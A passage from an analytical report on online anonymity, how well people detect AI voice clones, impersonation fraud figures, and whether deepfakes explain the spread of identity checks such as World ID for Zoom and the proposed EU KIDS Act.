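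The proposal seems to have lapsed. By August Victoria had a new premier, Ben Carroll, and the Premier of Victoria's *Stopping Workers Being Scammed And Stamping Out Hate* (2026) announced a bill aimed at hate groups that register as community associations. There is no sign that a demasking bill reached parliament. If one did, it lapsed with all other bills left unpassed before the November election, according to the Parliament of Victoria's *Parliamentary activity*. Labor lost that election, according to Xinhua's *Opposition coalition wins state election in Australia's Victoria* (2026). The winning Coalition had supported the sentiment of Labor's reforms without committing to vote for them, so it could still revive the idea.

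### Abuse silences people too

McKay's reason for supporting demasking is a serious challenge to the civil-liberties case. Online hate falls disproportionately on migrants, women, LGBTQIA+ people and people with disabilities, she told Information Age, so speaking publicly is harder for them than for everyone else. A woman who stops posting because strangers threaten her is silenced just as much as a whistleblower who fears exposure, so anyone who counts the speech that identity checks chill should also count the speech that abuse chills.

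The economist Saul Eslake would go much further than Victoria. In *We should tear down the veil of pusillanimous anonymity*, written after an attack on an Australian member of parliament, Eslake (2026) argues that platforms should have to obtain and publish commenters' real names. He points out that newspapers stopped printing unsigned letters decades ago. But a newspaper editor can agree to withhold a correspondent's name when there is good reason. Platforms could not do this under Eslake's rule, which would make abuse victims who answer back easier to find.

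Some evidence suggests that real names improve what people write. *User Anonymity and Information Quality of Social Media* compares two Chinese investment platforms that introduced real-name verification at different times, and finds that information quality improved on the platform that adopted it. Financial posts are a favourable case for real-name rules, because people can profit from misleading other investors and the threat of being traced may stop them. Average quality can also rise while a forum loses a few valuable posts from people who couldn't risk giving their names.

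South Korea provides the most direct test of whether identity checks reduce abuse, and the effect there was modest. To show that the rule led more people to speak than it silenced, its supporters would need evidence that targets of abuse returned to the forums. Neither the regulator's count nor Cho and Kim's study measured whether they did.

The case for unmasking is stronger when it comes to victims' need for someone to hold responsible. Cyber Daily quotes McKay as saying that platforms have insisted they will give user details only to law enforcement, so a victim can do little if the police aren't interested. A court order based on evidence can help that victim without identifying everyone else. But a platform can disclose only the information it has, so the order may not identify an abuser who used a throwaway email address and hid their network address. Legislators would then have a reason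 to make platforms collect names in advance, which would bring back most of the Korean rule.

Unlinkable credentials would resolve only part of the conflict. They would let a forum keep banned abusers out without knowing anyone's name, but nobody could tell a victim who wanted damages whom to sue. A designer could let a judge recover the name, but the same records could then be used to identify a dissident. Since users can't see for themselves whether a credential is unlinkable, some frightened speakers would stay silent even if it were.

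### Losing anonymity without a law

South Koreans could challenge their real-name rule because it was a law that a court could strike down. Anonymity can also lose much of its value without such a law, when people are still free to speak anonymously but platforms show their posts to fewer people or readers don't believe them. If this results from thousands of separate decisions, there is no single rule to challenge.

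When anonymity is lost by default, because anonymous speakers are ranked low, the harm differs from the risk of exposure under a real-name rule. These speakers are safe but go unheard unless they give up their anonymity. Those who do may be exposed just as badly as under a real-name law, although officially they chose to identify themselves.

Readers have some reason to discount anonymous claims because, as Marsili points out, they can't check an anonymous speaker's record, and the speaker has no reputation to lose by lying. Some speakers therefore give up part of their anonymity to gain credibility. On 4chan, a message board where most people post without names, users have posted photographs of themselves with the current date. They have also used "tripcodes", short codes generated from a secret password, to show that two posts come from the same person. Software that can generate a convincing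 photograph makes the dated photographs much weaker evidence, but it doesn't affect tripcodes, which depend only on the password.

Readers can judge a pseudonymous account by its record, which partly makes up for not knowing who runs it. Marsili gives the example of @SwiftOnSecurity, an X account known for reliable advice on computer security. But such a record takes time to build, and a nurse with one thing to report about her hospital has no earlier posts for readers to judge.

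Low ranking harms an anonymous post more than disbelief does. A reader who doubts the post has still seen it, and may change their mind if it contains a document they can check. When a platform ranks the post low, few readers get that chance. Neither *McIntyre* nor the German rule guarantees an audience, because *McIntyre* restrains governments rather than platforms, and the German rule gives people a right to use a service under a pseudonym but not to equal ranking.

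For a one-time speaker, the best protection is often someone who will check the claim and publish it under their own name. The nurse can show the infection records to a reporter, whose newspaper risks its reputation by publishing the story. Readers don't need to know who she is, and a reporter who can check the records may not need to know either.

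## Can people still recognise a voice or a face?

The earlier example of the daughter's call used invented figures for how often a listener accepts the real person and how often they accept a copy. Researchers have measured both rates, at least for voices.

### Matching a clone to its original

For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) recorded 220 Americans and cloned every voice with a commercial service, ElevenLabs. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners, who judged whether the same person was speaking in both. The two clips contained different words, and nobody told the listeners that some voices were synthetic. Some pairs combined two real people with similar voices, to check that listeners weren't answering "same" every time.

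They weren't. The typical listener said "same" for only 11% of the soundalikes, but for 83% of the pairs that combined a clone with its original. (The paper rounds the second figure to about 80%.)

In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 American public figures. Listeners accepted a clone as the original speaker only 59% of the time, but they also accepted two real recordings of one speaker, made on different occasions, only 69% of the time. The 59% figure may therefore make people look harder to fool than they are. When both clips came from a single recording, listeners said "same" 91% of the time.

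| Share of "same" answers | Barrington and colleagues (typical listener) | Tang and Groh (all judgments) |
|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one speaker | 100% | 69% |
| A clone and its original | 83% | 59% |
| Two similar speakers, both real | 11% | 26% |
| Likelihood ratio against a human soundalike | about 9 | about 2.7 |
| Likelihood ratio against a clone | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |

The ratios in the last two rows are rough, but the two experiments gave very similar results for clones. The invented figures also gave a ratio of 1.2 for a world in which every impostor uses a clone.

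A voice that sounds wrong is also weak evidence of cloning. Tang and Groh's listeners rejected 41% of clones and 31% of genuine recordings, so clones were only 1.3 times as likely to be rejected.

Some clones are much worse than others. For about a quarter of Tang and Groh's clones, most listeners thought they were hearing a different person from the original speaker. Quality also varies with the software, and the 2025 result may overstate how well people can tell clones from originals. In a later experiment with Mandarin speakers, listeners rated ElevenLabs' clones as much less like the originals than clones from two competitors.

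### Hearing that a voice is synthetic

Listeners who can't tell a cloned voice from the original when comparing the two might still notice that the clone sounds artificial. In a second experiment, Barrington and colleagues played single clips to 300 other people and asked whether each voice was real or AI-generated. Listeners correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, where guessing would have given 50%. About a fifth of the listeners did no better than chance on the clones.

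At those rates, a listener's feeling that a voice is fake should multiply the odds that it is by slightly less than two. If one call in twenty used a cloned voice, a listener who suspected a clone would be right about 9% of the time.

The experiment probably overstates how well people can spot a cloned voice on the phone, because its listeners had heard examples of clones first and were concentrating on the sound of the voice. A parent who has just heard about a car crash is thinking about the crash rather than the voice. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, also found that listeners leaned towards calling clones human.

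Practice hasn't helped much so far. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026) found that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic speech but did not make their answers more accurate. Popular clues can also mislead. Listeners in Barrington and colleagues' study often mentioned background noise, but it made no measurable difference to their accuracy, and ordinary phone calls are noisy anyway.

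### Familiar voices, accents and conversation

Most of these listeners were judging strangers' voices. Tang and Groh asked them to pick the speaker's name from a list of four, and in 78% of judgments they couldn't. A mother knows her daughter's voice well and may catch errors that these listeners missed.

Knowing a voice could also make a listener easier to fool. Tang and Groh cite earlier research showing that people often mistake two recordings of one stranger for two different people, but do so less often with voices they know. Someone who knows a voice has learned to recognise it when the speaker has a cold, is crying or is on a bad line, so she may excuse the same flaws in a clone. Neither experiment shows which effect is stronger for a close relative. Known frauds don't show this either, because the news rarely covers parents who recognise a clone and hang up.

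Accents offer some protection against voice cloning. In *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used three commercial systems to clone the voices of 20 speakers of standard Mandarin and 20 with heavy regional accents. With two of the systems, 67 native speakers rated the clones of accented speakers as less similar to the originals than those of standard speakers. With the third, ElevenLabs, the ratings did not reliably differ. Listeners also found the clones easier to understand than the originals, especially for accented speakers, which suggests that the software had softened the accents.

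A relative might therefore notice that a caller's accent is softer than usual. However, the researchers left out listeners from the accented speakers' own region, who are the most likely to notice. The protection is also unlikely to last if developers start trying to fix the softened accents.

Talking for longer may help a little. In Barrington and colleagues' data, listeners were better at judging whether a clip was real or synthetic when it was longer or unscripted. In a follow-up with 30 people, typical accuracy was 57% for scripted clips and 77% for unscripted ones. Barrington and colleagues suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions. But the follow-up was too small to separate the effect of length from that of spontaneity, and all the clips were recordings, so clones were not tested in live conversation. In the matching experiment, longer clips also made listeners more likely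 to say "same", in an analysis that included the clones.

A caller's words can give an impostor away even if the voice doesn't. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested this in live text chats, without any voice. They built a program to imitate one of the researchers, using ten years of personal messages. Twenty friends and colleagues then chatted with the program and the real researcher at once and had to say which was which. They were right in 13 of 20 rounds, too few to rule out guessing. In another ten rounds, judges compared the program's imitation of the researcher with imitations by the researcher's friends. They chose the program seven times, which could also be chance.

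The rules kept the players to a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from a skyscraper, and barred unrelated personal questions. So the game shows that a familiar writing style is poor proof of identity, but it didn't test the shared memories that relatives would use to check, such as last Sunday's lunch. Wellyanto and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which acquaintances ranked possible replies by how likely a particular person was to give them. Imitations failed with acquaintances but did far better with strangers, which is the best sign here that knowing someone still helps.

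### Faces and video calls

Barrington and colleagues report that, in earlier experiments, people could not tell real still portraits from generated ones. With videos of people talking, viewers did only slightly better than chance in some studies, but were at least 80% accurate in a large study of political speeches. Politicians are an easy case because most viewers know how they speak and what they are likely to say. These experiments date from 2024 or earlier and used recorded material, so the results probably overstate how well people can spot today's fakes.

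These studies also asked whether a face or video was real, and none tested whether people could recognise a colleague on a live call. The best-known early evidence is the 2024 video call that deceived an Arup finance worker in Hong Kong. According to Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram sembra uscita da un film* (2026), the first message concerned a confidential transaction, and the finance chief seemed to confirm the request on the call. The worker had rightly distrusted the message, so seeing faces left him worse off than the text alone. The case shows that a live fake can deceive someone who is already suspicious, but not how often, because nobody knows how many similar calls have failed.

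### Automatic detectors

Software that checks whether a caller's voice matches a customer's stored voice is a poor defence against cloned voices, because they are made to match. Tang and Groh expect a typical bank system of this kind to accept clones, including some that human listeners would recognise as a different person.

Deepfake detectors check audio for signs that a machine produced it. Barrington and colleagues write that forensic software does this better than people in some respects, but that most of it works on recordings, after the victim has hung up. Checking calls as they happen would require a phone company or an app to monitor private conversations. Developers of cloning software could add an inaudible watermark for phones to detect, but fraudsters would switch to software without one.

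Laboratory accuracy is also a bad guide to performance elsewhere. In 1962 Lawrence Kersta, who promoted identifying speakers from "voiceprints", or printed images of their speech, reported a success rate of 99.65%. Yang and colleagues explain in *The Voiceprint Fallacy* that his tests used isolated words and a closed set of speakers, and that forensic experts later rejected the method. They warn that modern speaker-recognition systems can also do far worse outside test conditions. Conditions vary from one phone call to the next, and new cloning software keeps changing what a detector has to find.

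Even an accurate detector would raise mostly false alarms if it screened every call. Suppose 100 calls in a million use a cloned voice, and a detector catches 95% of clones but wrongly flags 1% of genuine calls. It would flag 95 clones and about 10,000 genuine calls, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct. If the same detector screened only requests for large payments, where perhaps one call in twenty uses a clone, 83% of its alarms would be correct. Detectors therefore make more sense for a bank's payments desk than for a whole phone network.

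### What the fraud figures count

Official figures show large losses to impersonation, but only a small part of them involves cloning. Americans made more than a million reports of imposter scams in 2025 and reported losing $3.5 billion, nearly 20% more than the year before (FTC, 2026). Most of these scams involve someone posing as an organisation or an official rather than as a person the victim knows. Reports of government impostors rose by 40%, partly because of text messages about unpaid road tolls. Some of the costliest frauds began with fake security alerts that seemed to come from banks, according to Digital Watch's *US FTC reveals record losses from imposter scams in 2025*, and neither these alerts nor the toll messages require a copied voice.

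Reported losses to fraud of every kind rose faster still, by about 25% to $16 billion, according to the FTC. Impersonation's share of the total therefore fell slightly, which is not what one would expect if cloning had set off a wave of it. (Some investment frauds use fake videos of famous people, and the FTC counts investment scams separately.)

The FBI has begun to count crimes involving AI. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports 22,364 complaints and losses of nearly $893 million, about 4% of all losses reported to the bureau's internet crime centre. The count includes fake profiles, documents and videos as well as cloned voices. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* attributes $632 million of the losses to investment scams. The remaining $261 million or so includes losses from the cloned-voice "family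 in distress" calls that AARP, an American organisation for older people, mentions in its summary. On these figures, such calls account for at most a little over 1% of all reported losses.

The FBI says the true amount may be higher, because victims often don't know that a voice was synthetic. These totals also don't show how likely it is that a caller who sounds like someone's daughter is using a cloned voice. Cloning can be rare among all frauds and still be common in calls where people rely on a voice, because a scammer needs a cloned voice to impersonate a daughter on the phone but not to send toll messages.

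Surveys by companies that sell fraud protection deserve much less weight, because the companies profit from alarm and their respondents can't reliably tell whether they have heard a clone. Suppose that 5% of suspicious calls use a cloned voice, and that recipients judge voices as well as Barrington and colleagues' listeners did. They would correctly report most of the clones but also mistake a third of the real voices for AI, so the survey would show a share of 34%. If the true share were ten times higher, at 50%, the survey figure would rise only to 47%.

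### Confirmed and suspected clones

Investigators have confirmed voice cloning in a few cases. In January 2024, thousands of Democratic voters in New Hampshire received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. Barrington and colleagues report that the man who made the recording had been paid $150. The political consultant behind it was fined $6 million and faced criminal charges, and the telecoms company that carried the calls was fined $1 million.

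A much larger reported loss at an Italian bank is less firmly established. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) cites two unnamed sources who said fraudsters took €95 million from Fideuram, the private banking arm of Intesa Sanpaolo. Both banks declined to comment. In February 2026 Fideuram's chairman received a message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive, followed by a call from a man who sounded like a senior lawyer. The sources said the callers had used AI to copy the lawyer's voice. The chairman then told his finance department to make the transfers.

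The final loss is much smaller than €95 million. Reuters' sources said the bank had recovered roughly €53 million and some €36 million was still missing, which leaves about €6 million unexplained. il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l’IA truffate tre banche* (2026) puts the recovery at €59 million, which would account for the full €95 million.

Il Post, drawing on the newspaper Corriere della Sera, reports that the chairman knew the lawyer personally. If so, knowing the lawyer did not protect him. But he also received emails that seemed to come from the lawyer's firm, and the sum was normal for a deal of this type, so it is unclear whether he would have paid without the call.

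Il Giornale reports that Milan prosecutors are investigating two more suspected voice-cloning frauds against banks, of about €24 million and €2 million. According to Reuters, fraudsters imitating an Italian minister's voice in 2025 persuaded the businessman Massimo Moratti to transfer nearly €1 million, which he later got back. The three bank cases involve about €121 million before recoveries, while the average AI-related complaint to the FBI was for about $40,000. Cloning may add little to the number of frauds but still be very costly to the few organisations it hits.

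### How much weight is left

How reliably a voice or face identifies someone in a given setting depends mainly on how much reason impostors have to copy it there.

| Setting | Weight of the voice or face | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A relative calls for a chat | Usually enough | Few impostors bother to fake a call that asks for nothing |
| A relative calls and urgently needs money | Very little | An impostor making this call needs the voice, so clones are likely |
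| An executive orders a payment by phone or video | Very little | One success can pay for many attempts |
| A recording shows a public figure | Little, unless the source is known | Viewers can't reliably tell a good fake from a real recording |
| A stranger calls for the first time | None as proof of identity | The listener has no earlier voice to compare |
| People who know each other meet in person | Almost as much as before | Software can't copy someone's physical presence |

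In the first row, the listener is confident mostly because nearly everyone who calls for a chat is who they seem to be. People can trust voices every day without being misled, so they get little warning that a voice is weak evidence when the caller asks for money.

Recognising a voice is now far from enough to justify acting on the payment order. Suppose that 1% of calls asking a company to change a supplier's bank details are false. In the earlier model, the company would act only if that share were below 0.1%, so the voice would need a likelihood ratio of about 10. Barrington and colleagues' listeners achieved a ratio of about 9 against a human soundalike, but only 1.2 against a clone. At 1.2, hearing the right voice lowers the share of false calls only from 1% to 0.83%.

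## Is impersonation what is spreading identity checks?

Identity checks are spreading in 2026. A company that can't trust a voice or face on a payment call has good reason to demand other proof, so impersonation could explain some of the new checks. But many will apply to people opening a social media account or downloading a game, whom nobody suspects of posing as anyone else. To estimate how much of the spread impersonation explains, we can ask whether each check would exist if copying a voice or face had stayed difficult.

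### A badge for Zoom calls

Impersonation is the stated reason for World ID for Zoom, which became available to all of Zoom's enterprise customers on October 18, 2026. The identity check uses the credential that World issues after scanning a person's irises. When the two companies announced their partnership, Zoom said the check would reduce the risk of impersonation in financial approvals, healthcare consultations and executive decisions.

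*Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) describes the check as a three-way match. The participant takes a selfie in World's app, and the software compares it with frames from the Zoom video and with the picture World's Orb took at enrolment, a signed copy of which is on the participant's phone. If all three match, a "Human" badge appears on the participant's video for everyone on the call, including people who don't use World.

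Nusca (2026) writes in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* that the badge shows that people are human and are who they claim to be. Whether it shows who they are depends on whether the viewer already knows them. A fraudster wearing a copy of the finance director's face should fail the match, because it isn't the face he enrolled with. A colleague who knows the director can therefore rely on the face again. But the match doesn't involve a name, so unless the employer has tied the Zoom account to a particular employee, a fraudster could enrol with his own face, use any name and show a genuine badge to a client who has never met the director.

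By default, a Zoom account keeps its badge for 24 hours after a check, and employers can extend this to 30 days. A longer period means fewer interruptions but gives someone who takes over the account more time to use the owner's badge. ITPro's *Zoom launches new verification features to tackle AI impersonation* describes two features, then in beta, that would help limit this risk: a waiting room where people must verify themselves before joining, and checks on demand during a call. Companies can also require verification only for sensitive calls. This fits the earlier model, in which receivers first demand credentials where money and authority are at stake.

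Financial ties to World make its early customers weaker evidence of demand. World named five initial design partners: Bain Capital, OpenExchange, Outtake, Pantera Capital and VanEck Funds. Torpey points out that Pantera led a $52.5 million sale of World's cryptocurrency, WLD, in July 2026. Bain Capital's crypto arm joined that sale and had also bought WLD in a $135 million sale in 2025. Investors in WLD stand to gain if World ID catches on, so their decision to try it is weaker evidence that they fear deepfakes than the same decision by a company with no stake would be. They may well fear deepfakes too, since investment firms move large sums. World presented the product as part of a suite for banks and other financial firms, but named no bank as a customer.

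World also had its own reasons to look for a new use. It began as Worldcoin, which gave people cryptocurrency for having their eyes scanned, and the token has since lost about 95% of its peak value. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reported in April that the company had struggled to persuade everyday internet users to sign up. World was then announcing new or expanded links with Zoom, Tinder, DocuSign, Shopify and others. By October it was using the story of the Arup fraud to promote the Zoom badge.

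Employers could get people to sign up for World ID when the offer of a free token had not. World's sales material offers to set up an Orb in the office "so that any employee can verify their World ID". In 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered the project to delete biometric data because it had induced people to consent by offering them tokens. Employers can influence their staff much more than World can influence strangers by offering a free token, and staff who need a badge to join a meeting may not feel free to refuse.

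World ID would probably exist without voice cloning and deepfakes, but without them it is hard to see why anyone would want a badge showing that their face on Zoom is real.

### Other checks on calls

Some companies respond to impersonation without asking callers for credentials. *Deepfakes, social engineering push identity checks into live conversations* (McConvey, 2026) reports that Netarx, Onecom and Pindrop are adding continuous detection of fraud and AI agents to live conversations. Callers may pass these checks without knowing about them. Continuous detection has the drawbacks of any live detector, but it doesn't shut out people who lack a credential.

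The simplest case of impersonation forcing a change is voice authentication at banks, which a good voice clone can pass. When OpenAI previewed its own voice-cloning software in March 2024, it urged companies to phase out voice authentication for access to bank accounts. A bank that does so needs a replacement, such as approval in its app, which ties the customer to a device.

But the bank already checked its customers' identities, so it has replaced one proof with another. Counting every such replacement as a new identity check would exaggerate how far checks have spread. The change still matters to a customer who could use a landline but has no smartphone.

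### What the EU's age rules would ask of adults

The largest expansion of identity checks under discussion has aims other than stopping impersonation. On September 17, 2026, the European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, which would stop children under 15 from opening their own accounts on certain social networks and video platforms. Its aims, according to the Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, are to protect minors from risky services and AI systems and to replace diverging national rules with one age limit. The act is not yet law. The European Parliament and the member states were still working out their positions on December 4, according to *Irland will Sperrstunde im Netz einführen* (2026), a report by the German news site netzpolitik.org.

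The limit would affect adults because a platform can't tell a 14-year-old from a 40-year-old without some kind of check. Dreyer explains in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* that the limit would apply to services with features such as contact between strangers or recommendations based on profiling. Every platform with a large audience has at least one of these features, and small services get no exemption.

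Platforms would have six months to establish whether their existing users are under 15, and would then have to deactivate every account whose owner's age they couldn't determine. They could skip the check if they were highly certain that a user was old enough, for instance because of the account's age or a credit card on file. An adult who joined in 2012 might therefore never have to prove anything, while one who joined last year and has given no card details could lose the account by ignoring a request to prove their age. In the unravelling described earlier, silence gradually came to count against people as others disclosed, whereas this law would make it count against them from a fixed date.

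The checks would also reach well beyond social media accounts. *EU-Kommission will Netz mit Alterskontrollen zupflastern* (Meineck, 2026) describes a draft, leaked just before publication, under which online games, chatbots, AI companions and app stores would have to check users' ages before offering anything beyond a child-friendly version. They could estimate age, for example by scanning a face, while new social media accounts would require stricter proof based on something like an identity document.

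Adults who use the EU's age-verification app identify themselves to a provider, but show platforms only that they are over a certain age. To set up the app, a person proves their age to the provider using an electronic ID or a banking app, or in person at a place such as a post office. The European Commission says the app then saves only the fact that its user is over a certain age, without a name or birthday. When a platform requests proof of age, the app sends a statement such as "Age over 18: true". The user can keep writing under a pseudonym without the platform learning who they are.

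The simpler version of this design has a weakness. As Porcelli notes, the provider has seen every attestation it issued, so if a platform kept the one it received, the two might identify the user by comparing records. The app's preferred method, a zero-knowledge proof, is meant to avoid sending anything they could match. For a dissident, the choice between these methods may matter more than the promise that the platform won't see a name.

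The European Commission published a blueprint for the app in July 2025. In April 2026 it recommended that member states make age-verification tools available by the end of the year, and said it would publish a list of providers that meet its privacy and security standards (European Commission, 2026). The recommendation is not binding, and making the tools available does not require anyone to use them. The KIDS Act would impose that requirement on most platforms.

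Some of the Act's other requirements are harder to meet without identifying people. Parents could open restricted accounts for children aged 13 and 14, but would have to prove custody digitally. Unlike proof of age, proof of custody has to link a particular adult to a particular child. A credential could perhaps hide both names from the platform, but some issuer would have to record the link. *Irland will Sperrstunde im Netz einführen* notes that no digital proof of custody exists yet. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Länder haben Bedenken zum Kids Act*, reports that Germany is among the countries with doubts about this requirement and that Estonia opposes age limits.

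Ireland, which is leading the negotiations among member states, has suggested closing social media and video platforms for at least eight hours every night to anyone who hasn't proved they are over 18. An adult without proof could then be unable to watch a video at midnight. The proposal would require a credential just to read or watch, for reasons unrelated to impersonation.

### France and the United States

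In July 2026 France became the first EU country to ban under-15s from social media, with enforcement due to begin in September, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Europe's plan to protect kids online goes beyond an age ban*. The country's Constitutional Council then struck the ban down. According to Inside Privacy, a legal blog, the council found that the ban restricted free expression disproportionately and, separately, that lawmakers had failed to provide the privacy safeguards that age checks would need. Like the South Korean court, the council was weighing a check on everyone against a harm done by or to some. A law with better safeguards might answer the privacy objection but not necessarily the free-expression one.

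The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, writes that the Commission sped up its work on age verification because of growing tension over possible bans like this one in several member states. So the EU's project grew out of concern about children and competition between national and European rules.

What adults in the United States must show depends on the law and the company doing the checking. From January 2027, a California law will require people to enter an age or birth date when they set up a device, and the operating system will pass an age range to apps. Nobody has to show a document, so a child can lie, but an adult reveals very little. New York's 2024 law on addictive feeds makes platforms establish that users are not minors before showing them certain personalised feeds. Some other states require certain sites to verify age. Porcelli cites research finding that one company handles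 the checks for more than 60% of the sites that verify age in states that require it. That company often requires a face photograph, a government ID and the name of the site the person is visiting, so it learns far more than the person's age and can record which site they wanted to visit.

The scope of the EU's proposal is strong evidence that its sponsors are not chiefly worried about impersonation. Dreyer observes that the proposal does not cover messaging services. Fraudsters who pose as someone's daughter or boss use phone calls and messages, so a law against impersonation would more sensibly start there. An age check also doesn't establish who someone is. The man who called Sharon Brightwell posing as her daughter's attorney could have proved that he was over 18. Age checks might reduce the danger from adults who pretend to be teenagers to approach children, but those adults are not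 usually impersonating a particular real person.

The KIDS Act covers chatbots and AI companions, but its sponsors are worried about what those programs do to children, not about programs that impersonate people.

### Bots

Websites have other reasons to check whether a visitor is human. According to figures Porcelli cites, automated traffic made up more than 53% of web traffic in 2025. The puzzles that sites use to keep programs out no longer work well. By 2010 people were selling solved puzzles for as little as a dollar per thousand, and programs can now solve common ones.

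The 53% is a share of traffic, so a program that fetches 10,000 pages counts as much as 100 people who read 100 pages each. It doesn't mean that half of all accounts or callers are fake. Meta, in figures Porcelli also cites, estimates that about 10% of monthly active users on its services are duplicate accounts and 4% are false ones.

Recent AI isn't the main source of the bot traffic either. On the network of Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, people made 47% of requests for web pages in December 2025 and bots other than AI crawlers made 44%, so AI crawlers made at most about 9%. Publishers dislike AI crawlers for a commercial reason. Some send back as few as one visitor for every few hundred thousand pages they fetch.

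A crawler that copies a newspaper's archive isn't impersonating anyone. The newspaper only needs to know that a person is behind the request, which a personhood credential would show without a name. Bots can also help impostors by placing thousands of calls, but blocking crawlers from a website doesn't stop those calls. If bots lead websites to require credentials, these checks could become widespread without helping a mother who needs to know who is calling.

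### Making banks pay

Rules about who bears a loss can spread identity checks even if fraud stays the same. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most individuals who are tricked into sending a domestic bank transfer to a fraudster, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost.

The earlier model of a receiver shows how this changes a bank's decision. Suppose a bank gains £1 from carrying out a £10,000 transfer, and one such transfer in 1,000 goes to a fraudster. If the customer bears the loss, the bank has no financial reason to check transfers closely. If the bank must pay half, it loses £5,000 on one transfer in 1,000, or £5 per transfer. That is more than the £1 it gains, even though there are no more fraudsters. The bank would now tolerate fraud in at most about one transfer in 5,000.

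The bank could respond without demanding credentials, for example by delaying large payments, warning customers, or refusing to open accounts for people who look likely to receive stolen money. It will presumably choose whatever reduces its losses most cheaply, and some of the burden will fall on honest customers. The rules also cover people who pay for goods that never arrive, a fraud that needs no impersonation.

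Singapore's framework, which took effect in December 2024, is narrower than the British rules. It covers phishing in which someone poses as a business or public body, gets the victim's login details and uses them to take money. A bank that failed in its duties under the framework must cover the loss. If the bank met its duties but a phone company did not, the phone company must pay. The framework excludes payments that victims authorise themselves, so if a scammer cloned a daughter's voice and persuaded her mother to make a transfer, the British rules could apply but Singapore's would not. Neither would cover Brightwell's payment, which was in cash.

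Liability and cheap impersonation reinforce each other. Cloning can increase the number of successful frauds, and the company liable for the losses has a reason to prevent them. So a rise in bank checks after October 2024 would not show that cloning caused it, and banks that blamed deepfakes for the checks could be leaving out a more important reason, their own liability.

### Three explanations

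Cheap impersonation could be the reason identity checks are spreading, which would mean they wouldn't spread without it. It could also be a convenient justification for checks that companies or governments want anyway, or it could be bringing new users to identity systems built for another purpose. No single explanation fits all the main cases.

| Case | Stated reason | What an adult has to show | Likely without cheap cloning? |
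|---|---|---|---|
| Banks dropping voice authentication | Clones can pass | Some other proof tied to the account | No |
| World ID for Zoom | Impersonation in sensitive meetings | A live face that matches an enrolled one | World ID yes, the Zoom badge probably not |
| EU KIDS Act | Protecting children | Age to the platform, and often identity to a provider | Yes |
| Tokens for websites, as Porcelli proposes | Automated traffic | That a person vouches for the visit | Yes |
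| Bank reimbursement in Britain | Fraud victims' losses | Nothing under the rule itself, but banks may add checks | Yes |

The idea that impersonation is spreading identity checks fits the banks best, and it partly fits payment calls. It doesn't fit the age laws, which would affect far more people.

World's case gives some support to the claim that impersonation is only a pretext for identity checks. The company wanted users before deepfakes were a selling point, and it has changed its account of what the system is for. But even if its motive is selfish, its badge does address part of the problem that the Arup fraud exposed. The claim is much weaker for the EU's plans, because the Commission justifies them as protecting children rather than as a response to deepfakes. Critics may suspect that child protection is itself a pretext for identifying everyone, but that is a separate accusation,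 and the fact that the app withholds the user's name is evidence against it.

In the case of World ID for Zoom, impersonation seems mainly to bring new users to an existing identity system, and it may have its largest effect in Europe in the same way. Official plans for the EU's identity wallets always went beyond stopping voice clones. Burt (2026), in *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance*, reports that the KIDS Act would make these wallets the long-term means of checking age. Porcelli would use the same wallets to keep out bots. A company worried about impostors could then ask for a credential that customers already carry, which would be much easier than persuading them to get one.

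The case for credentials did not explain why anyone would get one while most people had none. An age law could give them a reason. The EU has about 450 million residents, 25 times as many people as World says it has verified. Once most of them had a wallet, a phone company or platform could treat people without one as suspicious, even though residents had been asked to get wallets to protect children.

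That outcome depends on which tool people install. The age-verification app holds only a statement about age, so it can't be used to identify a caller. A wallet holds data that identify its owner and can share them. If Europeans prove their age with the app and never use a wallet, the age law will do little to make identity checks on calls easier to introduce. If the wallet replaces the app, services that later want a person's name will only have to add a request to the same screen.

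### How to tell the explanations apart

Better evidence about timing would help separate the effect of impersonation from that of laws, because cloning became cheap almost everywhere at about the same time, while age laws and bank rules take effect on different dates in different countries. Suppose that after an age law, the share of new social media accounts that require proof rises from 5% to 80% in one country, while in a similar country without the law it rises from 5% to 10%. Then about 70 points of the first country's 75-point rise are probably due to the law. Impersonation could account for at most part of the other five, along with bots and anything else the countries share.

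France offers a test in the other direction, because a platform that prepared age checks for the ban can now drop them. If it keeps them for French users, the French ban isn't its only reason for having them. It might also expect the EU's law, want better data for advertisers or fear fraud, though keeping the checks wouldn't show which.

Companies' own records would help show why they buy World ID for Zoom. If firms buy it soon after an attempted fraud and require it mainly on payment calls, impersonation is probably the reason. Other motives become more likely if the buyers are mostly investors in WLD, or if the badge appears in routine staff meetings. Any comparison between firms would have to account for size, because large firms attract more fraud and buy more software of every kind.

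Changes in what verifiers ask for would show whether existing systems are being put to new uses. A service that first asked only whether users are over 18 and later asks for their names has gone beyond child protection, whatever reason it gives. Such changes should become easier to observe in the EU, where, as Porcelli notes, new rules on registering organisations that request data from wallets apply from December 24, 2026. These organisations must declare what data they intend to request and why, so researchers will be able to count how many request names and how many of those give fraud as the reason.

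## What past changes show: seals, signatures, photographs and passports

Voice cloning is too recent for anyone to know which of today's new checks will last, but older changes in how people proved their identity can be traced over centuries. If forgery drives societies to new credentials, people should have replaced each old proof with something harder to copy once forgers could copy it, but English history fits that pattern only in some cases.

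### Turf, knives and crosses

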